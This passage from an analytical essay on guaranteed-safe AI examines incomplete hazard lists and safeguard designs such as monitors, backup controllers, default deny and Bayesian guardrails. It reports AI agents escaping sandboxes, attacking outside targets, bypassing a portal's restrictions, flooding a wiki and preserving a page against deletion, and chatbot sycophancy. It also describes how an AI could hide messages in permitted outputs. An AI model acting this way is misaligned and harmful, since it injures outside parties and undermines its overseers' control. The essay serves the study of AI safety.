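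Both companies are describing their own products, though, and even a large reduction in misbehavior does not set a limit on it. If safeguards cut the rate from one agent in 50 to one in 5,000, a company that runs 50,000 agents should still expect about 10 cases.

Proponents can better argue that a narrow proof might have prevented the largest incident. In DARPA's tests, the microkernel seL4 kept professional hackers inside one section of a vehicle's computer. Similar software could enforce the rule that nothing leaves a sandbox except to approved destinations. OpenAI's engineers would have had to extend the proof to the package service, since it was an approved destination. This would be a lot of work, but the service is a program that people wrote, and its job is fairly simple.

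Such a proof would not have helped Anthropic, whose testers believed the isolation was already in place. A simple runtime monitor would have helped, because it could have tried to contact an outside website before each run and cancelled the test if the connection succeeded.

AISI's case is the hardest for GS AI because the agents were supposed to have internet access. The testers could have allowed access only to approved sites, and AISI now plans finer controls of this kind. But if an agent's job requires it to write to strangers, as the company founder in Byrnes's example would have to, a verifier must determine which messages will deceive or harm their readers. Proponents of GS AI have conceded that nobody can formally specify safety for such conversations.

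OpenAI concluded more generally that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". Its engineers change their systems constantly, and several changes that look harmless may together create a security gap. The company wants AI agents to attack its systems continuously to check that the properties it relies on still hold. This would find many gaps sooner, but like any testing, it could not show that none remain.

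### When access is unauthorised

Later discoveries made even the short rule about permission look less clear. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke in, because OpenAI also sends one when it cannot tell whether the information an agent read was supposed to be public.

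Some actions by AI agents are clearly unauthorised. In June an agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and the authorities heard about it only in September. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) also reports that an agent altered another organisation's database. It is less clear whether an agent may read a file of hospital statistics that has no password but that no page links to. The answer depends on what the hospital intended, which nothing on the server records. Engineers could have agents treat every such file as private, but the agents would then miss much information that its owners would gladly share.

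Another discovery hardly fitted the existing categories. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which the agents had been using to exchange information. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. When a moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent saved a copy under a title beginning with ZZZ. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

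OpenAI did not disclose the German incident and confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story (Nolan, 2026). The company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly count as either. Anyone could edit the wiki, and the harm was mostly the loss of a moderator's time. But the incident was an early sign of what happened to Hugging Face, and a useful reporting rule would have covered it. In September, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

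### Harms that developers listed late

All these cases involved agents in testing or training. Ordinary use of chatbots has produced clearer examples of harms that developers had not listed when they released a product.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had done well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured such sycophancy.

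The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict. People like agreement, so if nothing in the objective protects candour, a system can raise its ratings by being less candid.

Sycophancy was a known problem by 2025. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had reported it in five AI assistants in 2023, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, but it was not on the list of harms to test for before the release. OpenAI has since promised to test for it, and to block a release if testers have a bad impression of the model, even when the measurements look good. The second promise is more interesting because an experienced tester can notice a problem before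 anyone has named it, although a verifier cannot use that impression.

Emotional reliance on chatbots took even longer to reach the list. OpenAI described the risk in August 2024, in the safety document it published with GPT-4o, but did not announce until October 2025 that it would add the risk to its standard tests for new models. It estimated then that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. That is about 1.2 million of some 800 million weekly users.

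This harm is also much harder to specify than a break-in. Many people who confide in a chatbot are already lonely, and some may benefit from it. To apply Dalrymple's formula, an engineer would have to model how each user's friendships would have developed without the chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues' alternative definition requires knowing what level of reliance on a chatbot is normal, and nobody has had chatbots long enough to know.

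Legislators have had to extend their lists too. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment adds AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the prohibitions from 2 December 2026. The legislators could easily have foreseen the harm, because an app that produced fake nude pictures of women had already caused a scandal in 2019. They did provide for omissions by requiring the European Commission to review the list of prohibitions every year.

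Someone had described each of these harms before it reached the relevant list. This weakens the strongest form of the open-endedness objection, that people cannot conceive of what a general AI will do wrong. But it does little to help anyone who needs a complete specification before release, because experts have described far more harms than a developer tests for, and somebody has to choose among them.

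### What the official lists include

Developers of the most capable models publish frameworks listing the severe risks they watch for, and the EU's code has its own list.

| Document | Risks it names |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomous models |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
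| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research; AI that resists its operators' control |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, choosing to handle it through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies build similar products and can read the same research, so they probably disagree more about the purpose of such a list than about the facts.

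Under its stated criteria, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without AI, and either too sudden or too lasting to remedy afterwards. Severe means on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sycophancy would not qualify, and neither would the German wiki. These criteria are sensible for deciding where to concentrate, but the requirement that a risk be measurable excludes some risks regardless of how dangerous they are. To handle this, OpenAI keeps a second group of research categories for risks that do not yet meet all the criteria. In 2025 these categories included models that deliberately underperform in tests and models that undermine their own safeguards.

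OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked cyberattacks as a risk, and ExploitGym was meant to measure it. OpenAI was therefore watching for this kind of harm when the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the test was designed to show what criminals might do with the model after release, and the attack happened during the test.

Companies that sign the EU's code must always assess the four risks it names, and must also search for others that could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They have to consider what they know about the model and similar models, and decide which of the risks they find are serious enough to analyse fully. This is a practical version of Kaplan and Garrick's category for all other scenarios, except that companies have to look for the scenarios instead of only estimating how often they occur.

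A duty to search cannot guarantee that a company finds every harm, and the hospital and construction studies suggest that different teams would produce different lists. The duty does make it harder for a company to say that a harm was not its concern because no rule had named it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, so OpenAI's own short list remains central.

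### Why a list may not fit the next model

AISI had a defensible reason for giving its agents open internet access, since it had weighed and accepted the risk for earlier models. But it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated at least 16 hours. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI calculated that the length of task models complete with an 80 per cent success rate was doubling every 4.2 months, a rate that would make it about seven times as long in a year.

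These figures have considerable limits. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, and a correction in March lowered its recent values by up to a fifth. The tasks also come mostly from software work, where success is easy to check. Above all, a time horizon measures what a model can do when asked, not whether it will do things nobody asked for, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

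Still, the length of task an agent can complete affects which hazards belong on the list. If an agent usually loses track of its task after half an hour, analysts can reasonably leave out a plan that takes two days of steady work, such as winning the trust of a software project's maintainers, or might not even think of it. That omission becomes dangerous when an agent can work for two days, even if nothing else about the test has changed.

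AISI has also compared successive models in the same simulated situation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, so the figures do not describe the public product. But a developer who relied on the older model's record would have underestimated the risk by a factor of almost five. The Good-Turing estimate would fail here too, because it assumes that the source of surprises does not change.

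A model can change in this way even during training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A hazard analysis early in the run would have described a better-behaved system than the one the run produced.

Greater capability does not always make the problem worse. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it realised its target was real, and better models may understand more of what their owners intend. But developers cannot assume that this will hold for the next model.

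The proponents' one strong answer is to avoid relying on any estimate of what the AI can do. The proof about seL4 doesn't need to be revised when a more capable program runs in the confined section. But the proof depends on an accurate description of the computer and everything connected to it, and a more capable agent is more likely to find where that description is wrong.

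## Designs meant to stay safe when the hazard list is incomplete

Engineers who expect their hazard list to be incomplete can design for that. They can make the model allow for behaviour they have not foreseen, watch for signs that the model is wrong, or have the system refuse anything that nobody has shown to be safe. The six designs below do not need a complete list of hazards, but each requires people to decide something else in advance and makes the system less useful.

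### Proving safety for a set of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, which is a form of overapproximation. Computer scientists call such a model non-deterministic, meaning that it describes what may happen but not how likely each possibility is.

If B is the set of behaviours, the permitted actions are

Permitted(B) = {a : Safe(a, b) for every b in B}

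Adding a behaviour to B can remove actions from this set, but can never add one.

Suppose wind farms will produce 1,000 megawatts more than the country needs at three in the morning. The AI can offer households a discount for charging their cars at that hour. The grid's reserves can absorb a mismatch of up to 500 megawatts in either direction. If each penny of discount adds r megawatts of demand, a discount of d pence is safe when |1,000 − rd| ≤ 500. The verifier has to check this for every value of r that the engineers consider possible.

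| Range of responses in the model (megawatts per penny) | Discounts that pass |
|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 6.25 to 12.5 pence |
| 60 to 150 | 8.3 to 10 pence |
| 50 to 200 | None |

If demand actually rises by 140 megawatts per penny of discount, the narrowest model would have let the AI offer 12 pence. Demand would then rise by 1,680 megawatts, leaving a shortage of 680 megawatts. The middle model prevents this shortage. The widest model covers more unexpected responses, but no discount passes under it, so the AI has to turn off wind farms and waste the electricity.

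Engineers still have to choose the limits of the range and which quantities the model includes. If a popular app starts charging all its users' cars at the same second, the response may fall outside any range that engineers infer from past offers. At the far end of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. This assumes nothing about the surroundings, but a verifier can then prove only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs.

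The grid example works because the decisions of many households add up to a single number. Hatfield-Dodds rejects the claim that engineers can build sound overapproximations that still permit anything useful, and other critics have challenged proponents to sketch one for human psychology. Suppose the company's agent is about to email an accountant at another firm. As with a chatbot's advice, a model that includes every possible response from the accountant would make the verifier reject almost everything. To let any email through, engineers must exclude some responses, perhaps by assuming that no email of a certain kind will persuade a trained accountant to skip a check. Their evidence would come from emails written by people or weaker AI systems, and a more persuasive agent could make the assumption false.

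### Error budgets and short deployments

With an error budget, engineers accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit how often. If the error rate per step is ε, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that probability is 0.99 over 100 steps but only 0.37 over 10,000. A controller that issues one instruction a minute takes 10,000 steps in about a week.

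The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that none has happened yet*. Suppose exactly one error is certain to occur, at a random point in 10,000 steps. The chance of an error at any one step is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of completing all the steps without one is zero, not 0.37.

For a 99 per cent chance of avoiding errors for a year, the controller's engineers would need ε below about 1 in 52 million. As with aircraft software, testing alone could not establish this, because it would require about 300 years of operation without an error. New conditions make ε still harder to estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will change after deployment, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. An AI that searches for the best plan will also tend to choose plans whose results the model overestimates,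 so the model may be wrong more often about the chosen plans than about plans in general.

One response is to deploy the AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A proof that covers 100 steps is easier to find than one that covers 10,000. But if each period has a 0.99 probability of passing safely and nobody learns anything between periods, the probability that 100 in a row pass safely is still only 0.37. Safety improves when people compare the model's predictions with what happened and correct the model before the next period.

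Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar process for conventional systems, which they call bootstrapping. A type of aircraft may have to fly safely for a billion hours over its lifetime, but for only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are in service. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that the design has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can support the claim that it will fly safely for the first year. That year's flights then help support the same claim for the next year. The argument depends on the future resembling the past and on the engineers' initial confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can justify for systems that learn from data.

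The consequences of an AI's actions can also outlast a short deployment. An instruction to a power station has little effect after a few hours, but the company's agent could sign a ten-year contract in its first minute. The verifier would have to consider all ten years, however soon the agent's authority expired.

### Monitors and backup controllers

In the discount example, a runtime monitor could read the meters and hand control to a backup if demand rose by 150 megawatts per penny when the model allowed at most 120. The monitor can detect only errors that affect something it measures, and it must detect them while the backup can still help.

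The black-box simplex architecture includes this timing in the proof. It combines an advanced controller, which may be an AI that nobody understands, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers trust. A state is *recoverable* if the baseline controller could take over from there and keep the system safe. A checker confirms at each step that the system will remain recoverable, so engineers do not have to prove that the AI will always act safely.

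Suppose an AI earns money by selling electricity from a large battery when prices are high. In an emergency, the baseline controller would start a gas plant, which takes half an hour, and the battery would have to supply 300 megawatts in the meantime. The system is therefore recoverable as long as the battery holds at least 150 megawatt-hours. The battery now holds 240 megawatt-hours, and the AI plans to sell 60 in each of the next two steps, which would leave 180 and then 120. A checker that looks two steps ahead allows the first sale, and then the baseline controller takes over while the battery still holds enough.

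The proof is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. At each step, either the AI's action leads to another recoverable state, or the baseline controller takes over and keeps the system safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its actions, so it still holds after an upgrade to a more capable AI. The drawbacks are that the AI can never sell the 150 megawatt-hours and that the operator may lose efficiency while the baseline controller is in charge.

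However, engineers have to know which states are safe and be right about what the backup can do. If a faulty sensor overstates the charge in the battery, or if the AI has also sold the gas plant's fuel, the checker may wrongly classify the system as recoverable. In their self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions than the main system has. A grid backup that only has to prevent a blackout, regardless of expense, could likewise handle conditions that the main controller could not.

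Some systems have no safe state to return to. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so they want a backup. A backup for an agent that runs a company is harder to identify. Human directors could stop the agent from starting anything new, but they might not understand the business well enough to run it, and closing it would leave the staff without wages. Recovery is also impossible after some actions, such as publishing customers' medical records. The checker would have to recognise such actions in advance, so engineers would again have to list hazards.

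Critics favour monitoring but point out that anyone who really believed they had a guarantee would see no point in it. Proponents can answer that the proof guarantees safety only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. This is a good reason to have a monitor, but overall safety then depends on how often the monitor detects an error in time. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a deployment and the monitor detects nine failures in ten, a risk of 0.1 per cent remains. Engineers can measure the monitor's detection rate only for the kinds of failure they thought to test, so the critics are right that nobody has proved the final figure.

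### Refusing whatever is not on the list

Default deny applies Reiter's closed-world assumption to permissions rather than hazards:

- With a hazard list, the system may do a unless Forbidden(a) follows from the list.
- With a permission list, the system may not do a unless Permitted(a) follows from the list.

Forgetting an entry in a hazard list may cause an accident, while forgetting one in a permission list usually causes only an inconvenience. DARPA's quadcopter used the permission approach when it discarded every message that lacked the right credentials. GS AI comes close to this approach, since in Dalrymple and colleagues' design the verifier must approve the AI's output before the AI can affect the world.

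Refusing an instruction can itself cause harm, though. A grid controller that refuses every instruction while demand rises will cause a blackout. Default deny therefore needs a safe default action, much as the simplex architecture needs a baseline controller.

The designer also has to know what the permitted actions can do. OpenAI's package service, for example, let agents send each other messages as well. Permitted actions can be harmful in combination even if each is acceptable by itself. An AI allowed to buy and sell electricity could buy most of the available supply and resell it at a ruinous price.

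An AI might even hide messages in permitted outputs. Suppose that 1,024 different schedules for the power stations all meet the specification. The AI can send 10 bits to another AI that knows the code by choosing one of these schedules. If it issues a schedule every half-hour, it can send about 60 characters a day. Proponents suggest requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, engineers could limit how much information the choice of answer can carry. Requiring a unique answer is reasonable when one schedule is cheaper than all the others, but a task such as writing a plan for a company has no single correct answer.

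The greatest drawback of default deny is that it blocks new ideas. A permission list for Amazon in 1994 would not have included its cloud business. The agent could ask its owner to extend the list, but the owner might not have time to consider every request. If the agent took 10,000 actions a day, one in 100 needed approval, and each request took 15 minutes to consider, the owner would need 25 hours a day.

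More staff would not fully solve the problem, because some proposals would be hard for anyone to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a design may be too original for the tools that check it. For example, an aerodynamic simulator might fail on an aircraft whose left and right sides differ. They also warn that people who supervise automated systems typically either ignore them or trust them completely. Default deny therefore suits a controller whose useful actions are already known, but it would remove much of a general agent's value.

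### Giving pessimistic theories a veto

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail for cases where engineers have several theories of how the world works and do not know which is true. The guardrail rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. They compare this to a committee on which one unknown member is right. A majority might outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm cannot be lower than that member's.

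Their main result for changing conditions is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every proposed action x:

P(harm | x, D, τ*) ≤ max P(harm | x, D, τ), over all theories τ on the shortlist

Here D is the data so far and τ* is the true theory. In words, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate from any theory on the shortlist.

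To draw up the shortlist, the guardrail gives each theory an initial weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and ranks the theories by weight. A theory is on the shortlist if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The result requires α to be smaller than δ times the initial weight of the true theory.

The proof uses 1/w, where w is the current weight of the true theory. As data arrive from the world that theory describes, 1/w does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its initial weight. That is more than α, so it stays on the shortlist.

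The grid discount shows how much depends on α. Suppose engineers start with three equally weighted theories, and data then change the weights.

| Theory | Current weight | Chance that the discount causes a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Households respond as they did before | 90% | 0.01% |
| Households respond more strongly | 8% | 0.1% |
| An app starts charging all the cars at once | 2% | 20% |

The weighted average risk is about 0.4 per cent. For a guarantee at 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017. If the engineers set it at 0.01, all three theories are on the shortlist, the bound is 20 per cent, and the guardrail will almost certainly reject the discount. If they set it at 0.05, the theory about the app is no longer on the shortlist and the bound falls to 0.1 per cent, which is below the weighted average, and the guarantee no longer holds.

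The result also assumes that the true theory is among those considered. If nobody thinks of the app, and no broader theory covers it, that possibility has a weight of zero, and no amount of data will raise it. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to theories instead of hazards. The set can be infinite, so in principle it could include every theory that a computer program can express, but each would then start with a tiny weight. If the true theory started at one in a billion, α would have to be below 1 in 20 billion, and a great many far-fetched theories could then block an action.

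Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent chose among 10 options up to 25 times, and a hidden rule, with 1,024 possible forms, determined the average reward of each option. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, and the agent seldom caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were common. At values in between, the results resembled those of a guardrail that used the weighted average. A 95 per cent guarantee would have required α to be below about 1 in 20,000, and at that level the agent would probably have lost most of its reward.

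The risk allowed for each action matters as well, because it adds up over many actions. Even if a guardrail used the true rule and rejected every action with more than a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, an agent that took 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance, would have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

The method spares developers from writing down a definition of harm, but it needs a source of data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. An AI might tamper with that source so that harm goes unrecorded. Until it does, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both theories are likely to stay on the shortlist, and the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

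Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to calculate the weights and find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough. They expect to use machine learning for this, but an agent might then learn to exploit errors in the estimate of risk. To reduce excessive caution, they suggest that a mentor could show the agent examples of harmless behaviour.

### Guards, layers and recovery

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to treat the AI as an unreliable part and surround it with guards, separate systems that check its actions and intervene if needed. They call a guard assured if engineers can build and verify it by conventional methods, without machine learning. For example, an AI may fly a drone anywhere within a permitted area. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect that the drone is leaving the area and bring it back, whatever the AI does. Engineers can sometimes change a task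 to make such a guard possible. A shuttle bus on an isolated track, for instance, does not need an AI to recognise pedestrians.

Many other tasks require a guard that can interpret its surroundings, which usually requires machine learning. The guard may then make the same mistake as the AI. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber self-driving car detected a woman pushing a bicycle more than five seconds before it hit and killed her. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem.

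Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers, as in a nuclear plant. The plant's ordinary control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches its limits, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The limitation system does not have to be perfect, because its purpose is to make expensive shutdowns rare. An AI system could have a second, differently built AI as its middle layer and a simple assured guard as its last. But as with separately written versions of a program, engineers cannot assume that the two AIs will fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that some situations are hard for every system.

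A general-purpose AI is harder to guard because the guard cannot detect what people are using it for. A request to rewrite an essay may come from someone improving their English or someone committing plagiarism, and the guard cannot distinguish the two. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that general ethical rules would help much, since applying them would still require understanding the situation. They want AI developers to let the companies that build products attach their own external guards. A company that offers medical advice, for instance, can block questions about chemical weapons because its product never needs to answer them. This would help with products that have a specific job, but not with an agent that may take on any job.

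Where guards are inadequate, Bloomfield and Rushby turn to resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They want public bodies and citizens' groups to monitor AI's effects on society, including slow ones such as rising unemployment, and to prepare for them, for example by training people to work with AI. They also mention controls on dangerous materials and the development of antidotes as defenses against AI-assisted weapons. Many of these measures would help regardless of what causes the harm, so they do not depend on a list of everything an AI might do.

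But relying on resilience means accepting that some people will suffer harm before others respond, so it is unsuitable when the harm is irreversible, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. They suggest that similar methods could still detect near misses early enough for people to act. As the attack on Hugging Face showed, this works only if the people in charge heed the warnings.

| Design | What people must settle in advance | What they give up |
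|---|---|---|
| Overapproximation | Which quantities matter and how far each can vary | Actions that would be unsafe for any behaviour in the set |
| Error budget | How often the model can be wrong, and how long the effects of an action last | Long periods without a new check |
| Monitor and backup | Which states are recoverable, and what the backup can do | Reserves for the backup, and actions that nobody can undo |
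| Default deny | Which actions are permitted, and what they can do alone or together | New kinds of action |
| Bayesian guardrail | A set of theories that includes the true one | Actions that any plausible theory makes too dangerous |
| Guards, layers and resilience | What the last guard must detect, and which harms society can recover from | Some of the AI's freedom to act, and protection from the first instance of a new harm |
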